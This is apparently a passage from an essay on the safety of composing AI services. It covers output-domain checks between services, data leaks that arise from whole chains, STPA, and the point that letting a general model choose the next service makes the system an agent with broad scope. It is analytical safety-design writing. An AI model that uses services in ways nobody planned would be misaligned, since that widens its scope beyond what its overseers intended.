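Whether a combination of services brings the breadth back depends on how they connect. With 20 services there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible chains of five, too many to test one by one. Engineers can skip most of that work if they can show, for any service A that passes its results to a service B, that:

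outputs(A) ⊆ domain(B)

This means B can safely handle everything A might produce. There are at most 400 such pairs to check. The condition is realistic when A returns a temperature or one of five advisories. If A returns free text, nobody can describe the set of texts that B handles safely.

Even services that pass this check can do harm together. Suppose one service looks up a customer's records, another writes a summary and a third sends an email. Each can do its task correctly and a stranger can still receive the records. Someone has to examine the whole chain for losses like this, and STPA is a method for doing so.

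Relins and Birks would treat a whole chain as general if a general model performs any step in it. This makes sense for errors, which pass down the chain, but it doesn't account for how a restricted output limits what the model can do. A general model that can only return one of five codes can't publish a malicious software package, though it may still return the wrong code.

The most important design choice is what selects the next service to run. If a program calls the services in a fixed order, the task scope stays small. If a general model selects them, it can put them to uses that nobody planned, and the whole system becomes an agent whose scope is as wide as the services allow. Drexler acknowledges that services bring many risks of their own and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study. Companies also have a commercial reason to choose the general model,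 because adding another task then takes little more than writing a prompt.
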